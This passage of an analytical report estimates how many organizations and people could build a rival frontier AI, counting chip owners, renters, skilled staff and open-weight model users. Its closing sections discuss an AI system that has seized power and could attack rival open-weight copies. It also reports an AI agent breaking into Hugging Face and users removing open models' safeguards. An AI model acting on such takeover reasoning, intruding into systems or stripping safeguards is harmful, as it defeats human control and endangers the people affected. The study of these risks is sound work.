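| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,800 | 18 | 100–400 |

The last column is partly guesswork because it allows for Chinese companies, smaller clouds and private clusters whose owners publish little. The bottom row is the most uncertain.

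### Renters

Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are missing from these lists of owners. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Cloud companies owned virtually all of this hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But OpenAI and Anthropic control their chips through long contracts, so they still count as compute owners and add two to each row of the table. Oracle and CoreWeave, by contrast, own enough chips for a frontier run but have no frontier model of their own.

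Short rentals widen the group much further. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $21 million, compared with $100 million to buy them. A great many companies could afford that. The ceiling on the number of owners does not apply to renters, because one cluster of 2,900 chips could complete a full training run for each of three customers a year. The supply of chips still limits how many runs can happen at once.

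Renters need a provider with free capacity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in May 2026 that chip production now limited how much more AI compute could be built. CNAS (2026) also warned that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists. A newcomer with enough money may therefore still be unable to get 29,000 chips at short notice.

Renting also makes it hard to tell who belongs to the group, because even a complete register of chip owners would not show who was training models on the chips. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and there may be several layers of contracts between owner and user. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them on to its customers. Meta owns an enormous number of chips and has signed deals to rent more from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX has rented some of its capacity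 to its competitors Anthropic and Google. US export controls generally permit Chinese companies to rent chips in data centers abroad, and estimates of Chinese-owned compute leave these chips out.

### The tenfold gap in compute

An organization with enough chips for one large run can still have far less compute than the leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Even the largest owners are running short of cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

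Epoch AI argues that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably won't catch up by using it ten times as efficiently, because most ways of saving compute are also open to the leaders. If a better algorithm doubles everyone's efficiency, the gap stays tenfold. Scarcity may lead poorer laboratories to take risks on unusual designs, but richer ones can test more ideas, and some discoveries save more compute in larger runs. Richer laboratories also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

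Followers can copy discoveries instead of making them. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders read their rivals' papers too. A follower who understood a new method on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

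Distillation favours followers. Epoch cites the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3. The version with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent on the same test, but only 33.8 percent on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5. A small model can therefore reproduce some skills much better than others. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

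DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against Epoch's view. R1 came out in January 2025, months after OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and came close to it on some benchmarks. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher. At 40 percent of peak speed, fewer than 1,200 H100s could have trained R1 in 100 days. A count that began at 2,900 chips would have missed an organization with just enough hardware for that run. But the estimate leaves out experiments, so DeepSeek used more computing power in total. It also had the benefit of OpenAI having already shown that reasoning models worked.

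Moonshot's result on one test of practical tasks in late 2026 also suggests that followers can stay close. So far, having much less compute seems to have delayed the best followers by months rather than shutting them out. Epoch's argument is more convincing about who will lead than about who could build something nearly as good. The delay could grow if AI systems start doing much of the leaders' research, because laboratories with more chips could run more of those systems.

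### The suppliers behind the owners

All owners of computing power depend on a few manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the equipment and materials that nuclear exporters control because they have both civilian and military uses. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which reduces their dependence on Nvidia but not on the factories that make the chips.

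China's difficulties suggest how long it takes to replace these suppliers. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's. If a large country with a strong electronics industry needs this long, a new company is very unlikely to make its own chips within a few years.

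Having few suppliers limits who can get new chips, but it does much less to limit who can use chips already sold. If an owner's supplier closed tomorrow, the owner could keep training on its existing chips until they failed.

### Training across many sites

Most estimates of what a cluster can train assume that its chips are in one place. For the largest runs, supplying enough electricity to one site may be impractical. If the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, more than any existing industrial site uses. Pilz and colleagues therefore think companies may split training runs among several locations.

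The usual way to train a model across several sites is to give each site a copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes to their weights and average them. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of changes is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. A training step may take only a few seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time idle. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the changes or exchanging them only every few hundred steps, but this can make the model learn less from each operation.

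When a company links its own sites, all its chips become relevant, rather than only those in its largest data center, but the number of compute owners stays the same. Pooling between small owners would change the count. Ten organizations with 2,900 chips each could in principle complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which none of them could do alone. In an early and far smaller attempt at pooling, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens in late 2024, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 170 times less than 10²⁵. Belfield lists advances in distributed training and much better algorithms among the developments that would weaken his case for controlling AI through chips.

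### Smuggled chips and older stock

Ownership estimates depend on sales records, which leave out chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the compute in China. It would be enough for at most four holdings of 145,000 chips or about 230 holdings of 2,900, so smuggling could add far more owners at the lowest level than at the highest. The estimate does not identify the buyers, and the number of organizations that have received the chips is unknown.

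The count also misses some older chips, because Epoch's ownership data begin in 2022 and are less complete before 2023. Air Street Press tracked about 41,000 A100s, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, compared with about 461,000 chips of the H100's generation. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so the tracked A100s together could complete four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, but not one of 10²⁶.

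## Counting the people with the skills

An organization with a cluster of chips also needs people who can train a model on it. These people are harder to count than chips, because skill comes in degrees and isn't recorded the way chip sales are. Recent estimates of the AI workforce in the United States alone range from about 220,000 to nearly 28 million, depending on who counts as working in AI. To work out who could build a rival AI, it makes sense to start with the few people who have led a frontier training run, then add wider and wider groups who would have to learn more and more before they could do it.

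### Inside the laboratories

Nobody seems to have counted the people who have led a frontier training run, but the number of models allows a rough estimate. Several people share the leadership of a large run. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, credits an overall lead and separate leads for areas such as infrastructure, supercomputing and training throughput. If each run has about ten people in such roles, the 33 large models that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 involved about 330 leading positions. Fewer than 330 people filled them, since someone who leads one run often leads the next at the same company. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models, or about 770 positions on the same assumption. This suggests that a few hundred people have this experience, and probably fewer than a thousand.

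The technical staff of the frontier laboratories are a much larger group. Anthropic applied for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and its registration statement gives a headcount. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company had 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. That figure includes non-technical staff such as lawyers and salespeople. If a third to a half of the employees work on models and the systems that train them, Anthropic has roughly 1,800 to 2,700 technical staff. Glass.ai, which compiles business data from the web, has estimated that four leading AI firms together have more than 11,000 employees, but Anthropic is growing so quickly that any such total is soon out of date.

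Other developers have far fewer people. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model it released in December 2024, lists about 200 contributors, of whom around 150 did research and engineering. A total of 5,000 to 20,000 technical staff seems plausible for the seven or eight developers near the frontier. The total would be near the low end if two of them are as large as Anthropic and the rest have a few hundred technical staff each, and near the high end if all of them are that large.

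### Active researchers

Most machine-learning researchers work outside these companies, at universities, in government institutes and in other industries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts them using records from Zeki Data, a company that identifies people by their visible work, such as papers, data sets and models. In 2025 there were 220,520 of these "authors and inventors" in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed is about 523,000.

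China is not one of the 21. It produced 29 percent of the 2024 AI papers whose authors' country is known. If it also has 29 percent of the people with the skills, it would add around 215,000, for a total of about 740,000.

Many of these people have never worked on anything like a frontier model. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialities, and someone who published a method for reading X-rays counts as much as someone who trains language models. In the United States, 42 percent of the group have a doctorate.

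Interface, a European think tank, sorts people by their work instead of their publications. For Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), its researchers used data from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles. From the profiles of 616 million workers in September 2025, they identified about 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries. A language model read the profiles and assigned people to three tiers:

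- Tier 0 is for people who know something about AI or take an interest in it but do other work.
- Tier 1 is for software and data professionals who use simple machine learning at most.
- Tier 2 is for people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the family of methods behind all current frontier models.

Interface describes the 1.6 million as technical professionals, but the total appears to include tier 0. Tier 2, the deep-learning researchers and engineers, matters most here. Germany has over 17,000 people in tier 2, more than 75,000 in tier 1 and nearly 25,000 in tier 0, so tier 2 makes up 14 to 15 percent of the German total. The share is 14 percent in San Francisco but varies elsewhere. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), which introduced the tiers, reports 27 percent for South Korea, the highest of the countries it covers. If 14 percent is typical, there are about 230,000 deep-learning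 researchers and engineers outside China.

Conference attendance gives a rough check on that figure. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 about 26,000 people attended NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, and that total attendance at 16 major AI conferences was about 101,000. Some people attend several conferences a year and many researchers attend none, so these numbers are reasonably consistent with a population of a few hundred thousand.

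### People who develop AI for a living

The most careful count of AI developers covers only the United States. It comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wanted to separate people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs. They started with job advertisements because these describe the work a person will do.

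Experts first read 1,023 job advertisements and marked 230 as AI development jobs. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita then wrote more than 60 rules for sorting advertisements automatically. Some rules checked for particular words. For example, the job title "attorney" counted against an advertisement. Other rules used a language model to assess the duties, so a business analyst job counted if it involved helping a team develop an AI product, but not if it involved building dashboards. They used software to combine the results of all the rules into labels for 50,000 advertisements, then trained a simple statistical classifier on those labels. On a small set of hand-labelled advertisements, the classifier found 96 percent of the AI development jobs, and 86 percent of the advertisements it flagged were for such jobs.

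The classifier identified 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs among 484.6 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, or about three in a thousand. In the test set the proportion was about four in ten, so the error rate in the full data could be quite different.

To get from advertisements to people, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita made a calculation for each occupation and added up the results:

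AI development workers = sum over occupations of (share of advertisements that are for AI development × number of people employed)

For example, 52 percent of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so in a country with 100,000 data scientists, 52,000 would count as AI development workers. The share was 94 percent for machine-learning engineers. The total for March 2026 was about 519,000, or 0.3 percent of American workers.

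The method assumes that current employees do the same mix of work that job advertisements describe. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs. In a growing field, this assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because new positions involve more AI than existing ones.

The count of 519,000 includes people who train models, but also anyone who adapts an existing model or writes the software around it. It even includes project managers with no technical AI skills if their role contributes directly to development. Most of the 519,000 have probably never trained a large model from scratch.

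The United States has 42 percent of the authors and inventors that Stanford HAI counts outside China. If it also has 42 percent of the AI developers outside China, there are about 1.2 million of them. Interface's data give about 1.3 million, after removing tier 0 from the 1.6 million on the assumption that its share is the same as in Germany. The definitions differ enough that some of this agreement must be luck. The worldwide total, including China, is probably between one and two million.

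### A search among three million consultants

These counts are little help in estimating how many people outside the AI industry could already do research-level work. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such people in IT consultancies, which employ huge numbers of engineers and lend them out to other companies. They wanted to find staff for AI safety research, but the skills they looked for overlap with those used at a frontier laboratory.

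Schons and colleagues screened 2,121 organizations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services, with 3.27 million employees between them. Two people rated 585 résumés by hand, including some from AI laboratories, to decide who counted as technical research talent. The researchers used these ratings to choose keyword filters and language models for classifying other résumés, then combined the results in a statistical model for each company.

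Their central estimate for all 403 companies was 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. They detected no such people at 126 of the companies. The 20 largest consultancies, each with at least 10,000 employees, had an estimated 401, hardly more than the 398 at 76 companies with 100 to 999 employees.

The method did badly when checked on Anthropic, where the answer was known. Its median estimate was nine researchers, at a time when the company had about 2,000 employees. Schons and colleagues explain that they had no language-model ratings of Anthropic's résumés and had filled the gap with artificial data. They had also chosen starting assumptions that suit consultancies, where researchers are rare, much better than they suit Anthropic. But the figure for the giant consultancies, with an interval of 57 to 1,474, has a similar weakness, because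 the most detailed résumé data excluded companies with more than 50,000 employees.

Schons and colleagues also tested some companies directly. They approached 97, including many that were not among the 403 consultancies, and eight completed a three-day trial. Each had to program a new method for making a model forget selected knowledge and fit it into existing research code. Three scored above 90 percent, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. Companies that volunteer are likely to be better than average, but the result shows that some teams outside the well-known laboratories can do demanding research engineering at short notice.

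If the world has 30 million software workers, and research talent is as rare among them as it is in these consultancies, about 10,000 of them could do this kind of work now. That is no more than the number of technical staff at the frontier laboratories.

### The latent pool

Far more people could learn the skills than have them now, but how many depends on the time available. A frontier run needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, people who collect and clean data, and researchers who can predict from small experiments how a large model will behave. An experienced software engineer could learn much of the data and systems work in a year or two. Judgment about very large runs takes longer to develop, because people mostly acquire it by working on such runs, and few organizations have enough chips for them.

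Laboratories also recruit from outside the field. Contrary Research, the research site of an investment firm, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in late 2024 that the company had focused on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast." Governments plan to train far more people. Interface describes an institute in Hyderabad, India, that aims to train 250,000 AI engineers, more than the estimated number of deep-learning specialists outside China today. However, most graduates of such a program would use existing models instead of training new ones.

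If people had one year to learn, the latent pool would consist mainly of the one to two million who already develop AI systems. Five years would bring in software engineers, physicists, mathematicians and others with a strong technical education. If one in ten of 30 million software workers had the ability and the interest, they would add three million people. No study has measured this proportion, and it could easily be several times higher or lower.

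| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Have led part of a frontier training run | A few hundred | Number of large models, with about ten leads each |
| Technical staff near the frontier | 5,000–20,000 | Company headcounts and DeepSeek's author list |
| Deep-learning researchers and engineers | About 230,000 outside China | Interface, 2025 data |
| People who develop AI systems for a living | 519,000 in the US, perhaps 1–2 million worldwide | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, March 2026 |
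| Latent pool, given five years | Several million | Guess from the number of software workers |

The groups are not perfectly nested. For instance, a doctoral student may do deep-learning research without having a job in AI development.

### Why estimates differ a hundredfold

Even within one country, the numbers depend mostly on the definition.

| Country | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Deep-learning researchers and engineers (Interface) | 17,000 |
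| Germany | AI authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | 48,520 |
| Germany | All three tiers of AI professionals (Interface) | About 117,000 |
| United States | AI authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | 220,520 |
| United States | AI development workers (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 519,000 |
| United States | Everyone in an AI-related occupation (CSET's older method) | Nearly 28 million |

Job titles account for the biggest difference between counts. CSET's older method counted everyone in certain occupations, whatever their duties, which included about one in six American workers. Its new method counts only some of the workers in those occupations, and the total is less than a fiftieth of the size. Titles also mislead in the other direction, since managers such as vice presidents of engineering make up a large part of CSET's new total.

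Counts based on professional profiles depend on how people describe themselves. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates who listed AI skills grew 80-fold, according to Interface. Some of them had learned new skills, but others had presumably only updated their profiles. Such counts also exclude people without a public profile.

The missing countries matter more than the missing individuals. Stanford HAI's figures leave out China, and Interface has very little data on people who work there. Interface cites other research that puts the technology workforces of cities like Beijing and Shanghai above 500,000, but that includes all technology workers, not only those in AI. The gap also distorts comparisons over time. The Chinese-trained share of AI professionals in the United States fell from 10.6 percent in 2024 to 7.7 percent in 2025, and anyone who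 moved back to China dropped out of the data even though they still have the skills.

Publications are an especially poor measure of skill at the frontier. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025 but only about 11 percent of AI papers in 2024. It also reports that the number of the 100 most-cited papers that came from industry alone, without university co-authors, fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. An engineer who has spent three years keeping training runs going at a secretive company may have published nothing, but is more useful for building a rival AI than most people who have published.

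### How fast the numbers grow

The best-known older figures are from 2017. One widely quoted estimate was that about 10,000 people in the world could lead a serious AI project, while the Chinese internet company Tencent counted 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners. Tencent's figure can't be compared reliably with the newer counts from Stanford HAI (523,000) and Interface (1.6 million), because all three define the group differently and the newer two omit China. The comparisons would imply growth of 7 percent and 23 percent a year, respectively.

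Interface's two editions look more comparable and show no growth, with both giving about 1.6 million people. But Interface classified profiles from 31 countries for the earlier study and covered 84 in the later one, and the underlying database shrank from 659 million people to 616 million. These changes could have hidden a real increase.

Growth rates are more reliable when they come from a single source. Interface reports that the European Union's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, growing about 10 percent a year. The number of AI papers in Stanford HAI's data grew about 9 percent a year, from 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Demand may now be growing faster, since about a fifth of all AI development jobs advertised in the United States since 2010 appeared in 2025.

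Anthropic's staff grew much faster than any of these populations. Going from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months is a growth factor of

(5,300 / 940)^(12/21) ≈ 2.7 a year

Universities cannot have trained new researchers at that rate, so most of the growth must have come from hiring people who already had the skills. Hiring a physicist or an engineer from another industry adds to the number of people with laboratory experience, while a move from OpenAI to Anthropic does not. This group can therefore grow much faster than the field as a whole, as long as the laboratories can pay and the wider pool still has suitable people. At Anthropic's rate, the company would have more than 100,000 staff in three years, so this growth must slow soon.

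### The size of a sufficient team

Author lists and small companies give some idea of how many people a frontier model needs. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, has 31 authors. Meta's first Llama paper, from early 2023, has 14, although Llama was not at the frontier. Later teams were larger. About 150 researchers and engineers worked on DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 people, many of whom worked on the model only part of the time. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said that Anthropic grew from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year before November 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of its time, in March of that year, when it probably still had close to 300 people.

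By the standards of 2024, a sufficient team had roughly 150 to 300 people. According to press reports, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that about 150 AI researchers with enough money could create a company like OpenAI. This was a passing remark, not the result of a study, but his figure matches DeepSeek's list.

Author lists can undercount the people involved, because they leave out engineers at cloud companies and volunteers who write widely used free software. DeepSeek also benefited from years of research published by others. A team that had to discover its methods for itself would need more people or more time. But AI tools may have let smaller teams do the same work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although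 code volume is a crude measure of progress.

The number of possible teams depends on the scarcest skill. If the frontier laboratories have 10,000 technical staff and a team needs 150, there are enough for about 67 teams. If each team also needs ten people who have led part of a frontier run, and only 300 such people exist, at most 30 teams can form. Experience in directing research seems hard to replace. In trials by Schons and colleagues, even very capable consultancies preferred to have an outside senior researcher set their goals.

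Thirty teams would be more than enough for the 10 to 20 compute owners who could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Perhaps 100 to 400 owners could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so at that size experienced leaders would be scarcer than clusters. But requiring ten experienced leaders is probably too strict, because whenever a company has trained the largest model yet, the people in charge had never led a run that large.

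## Counting the users of open-weight models

People need years of training to help build a frontier model, but anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download an open-weight model. Whether these users count as possible builders of rival AI depends on what they can do with the model.

Most downloads go through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, data sets and small applications. When Nvidia agreed to buy the company behind the site in September 2026, Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used it. Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users for 2025, so the number grew by almost 40 percent in about eight months. The site now holds more than 3 million models, and Stanford HAI reports that uploads of new models more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. The user counts only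 approximate the number of people who use the site, because some people have several accounts, others signed up once and never came back, and most models can be downloaded without an account.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, up 24 percent in a year. Only 206,880 of them, less than 4 percent, had ten or more stars, which users give to projects they like. Stanford HAI describes most of the rest as personal or experimental work that attracts little attention. The 5.6 million total is not a direct count of people who work with model weights, because it leaves out the Chinese sites Gitee and GitCode and may include projects that only call someone else's model over the internet.

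### Why downloads are not users

The most popular files on Hugging Face have far more downloads than the site has users. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts sentences into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, it was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or 86 times for every registered user, so downloads can't be treated as a count of users.

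Most of these downloads must come from software. A company's test system may fetch the model again whenever an engineer changes a line of code, and a service that starts a thousand servers may download it a thousand times. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face avoids counting each piece of a large model as a separate download, but its totals still include automated systems and repeat visits by the same user. AI coding agents now add to the traffic, and the site has recorded tens of millions of requests from them.

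Cleaning the download data greatly reduces the totals. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) assembled a download history that Stanford HAI considers less noisy than the raw counts. It contains 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years, not much more than the raw total for one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months.

Downloads can also undercount users. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of its machines, and people who use an open-weight model through a website never download anything. The totals are most misleading about powerful models, because models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. Most of the 18 million users have probably never run a model near the frontier on their own hardware.

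### How many people change a model

Hugging Face records which uploads are derivatives, meaning they are based on another model, and these are better evidence that people are changing models. The mid-year report, as Constellation Research quotes it, lists 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared every day.

Many derivatives have had no further training. The site has 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, often with each weight stored less precisely to save memory. Alibaba's Qwen team made 54 of these copies. If all 28,531 count as derivatives, they make up about a fifth of the Qwen total.

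Any estimate of the number of people behind the uploads is a guess. If the average uploader has published three to ten models, the site's 3 million models came from 300,000 to 1 million people and organizations. Removing a fifth for conversions leaves 240,000 to 800,000. Others change models without publishing the results, especially companies with confidential data. If there are one to three of them for every public uploader, the total is roughly 500,000 to 3 million. This total probably includes many of the one to two million people who develop AI for a living.

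Changing one of the largest models is harder. In each month of 2026, the largest open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a model at the bottom of that range takes up 1.5 terabytes, which fills the memory of 19 H100s. At $3 per chip-hour, renting them costs $57 an hour. Retraining every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also has to store the corrections and some running averages. That requires at least 150 chips, or about $76,000 for a week. (Training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone costs much less.)

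Thousands of companies and universities could pay for that week. Fewer have engineers who can keep a job running across 150 chips, so the number of people able to retrain a model this large is probably in the tens of thousands.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of around three months.

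A four-month lag seems inconsistent with an 8-point gap, because the top score rises by about 14 points a year and 8 points should take nearly seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. The mismatch may arise because researchers usually measure lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis' index. In June, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Just after a big jump in closed models, an open model can be only a few months behind by this measure and still be much less capable.

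How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published its first comparison of their cyber skills. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched a closed model released seven months before it. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

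Later results are near the top of AISI's range. In October, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, on which open models trailed by about seven months. These tests each cover one skill, so they are weak evidence that the general gap has grown since May.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. If the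 true general gap is between Epoch's figure and twice that, open models are four to eight months behind.

The gap can stay this small only as long as companies keep publishing strong models. In almost every month of 2026, the largest open model came from a Chinese laboratory, and most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were built on Chinese ones. Companies also change their release policies. Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases. If a handful of companies stopped publishing, the gap would grow by roughly a month every month.

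### What people can do with the weights

People who have a model's weights can run it for purposes its developer would not allow. In 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to analyze the attack code with closed models, but safeguards blocked the work, so the staff finished it with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

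Weights are also a starting point for further training. *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (Stanley, 2025), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, which takes most of the compute, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. Post-training then develops particular abilities, for example by having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing what works. Someone with the weights can skip pre-training. Post-training at the leading companies already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, but experts Stanley cites think many more organizations could manage simpler versions.

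However, people who download GLM-5.3 do not get the training data, training software, or results of failed experiments that Z.ai would use to build its successor. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open code, according to Stanford HAI. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says more generally that publicly available AI projects are not necessarily open in a meaningful sense. The experiments are expensive to repeat. Even Z.ai and MiniMax, which can learn from the leaders' published work, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

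### Distilling a model into a smaller one

An open-weight model can also serve as the teacher in distillation, and nobody can cut off access to it. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. For a student with 32 billion weights, one pass through that much text takes

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A single H100 could do this in about 22 days, not counting the work of generating the text. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 13,000 times as much compute.

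DeepSeek's student models were Qwen models of different sizes. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
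| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so even the largest student model needs only about a twentieth as much memory as R1.

The two largest students kept most of R1's ability, but below 14 billion weights, scores on the harder tests fell quickly. The drop is much smaller on MATH, because its problems are easy enough for small models. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. R1 scored 46.5 points above that and the smallest student 8.8, so by this measure the student kept less than a fifth of R1's ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of skills.

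The results also understate the cost of distillation for someone starting from nothing, because Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models on trillions of tokens before DeepSeek's distillation added reasoning skills. Distillation also does little to help a model surpass its teacher. Epoch expects laboratories that want to do so to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, in which a model learns by trial and error.

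### Whether these users belong in the count

A downloaded model could threaten an AI in power as much as one that its users built themselves. If a developer published a strong enough model, everyone with suitable hardware could have it within days. Weaker open models also matter, because if the leading laboratories all closed, other organizations could continue from weights that were four to eight months old instead of starting again. An open model can also write code and run experiments, which reduces the number of skilled people a team needs.

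However, nobody has released the weights of a superintelligence. Soares's scenario begins when one already exists, and the open models available then would probably be several months older. In those months the frontier would have moved from systems that humans could control to one that they could not, so a gap that looks small now might be decisive. Most fine-tuning makes a model better at a particular job without making it much more capable overall. Making it far more capable than the original takes a large training run, and few users have enough chips for one.

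Counting users also overstates the threat to an AI in power, because a million copies of the same model are not a million independent rivals. The AI could download the model too, look for weaknesses, and use any it found against every copy. A rival's strength would also depend on how many copies could run at once, and one person with a rented server could run far fewer than a system that might control entire data centers.

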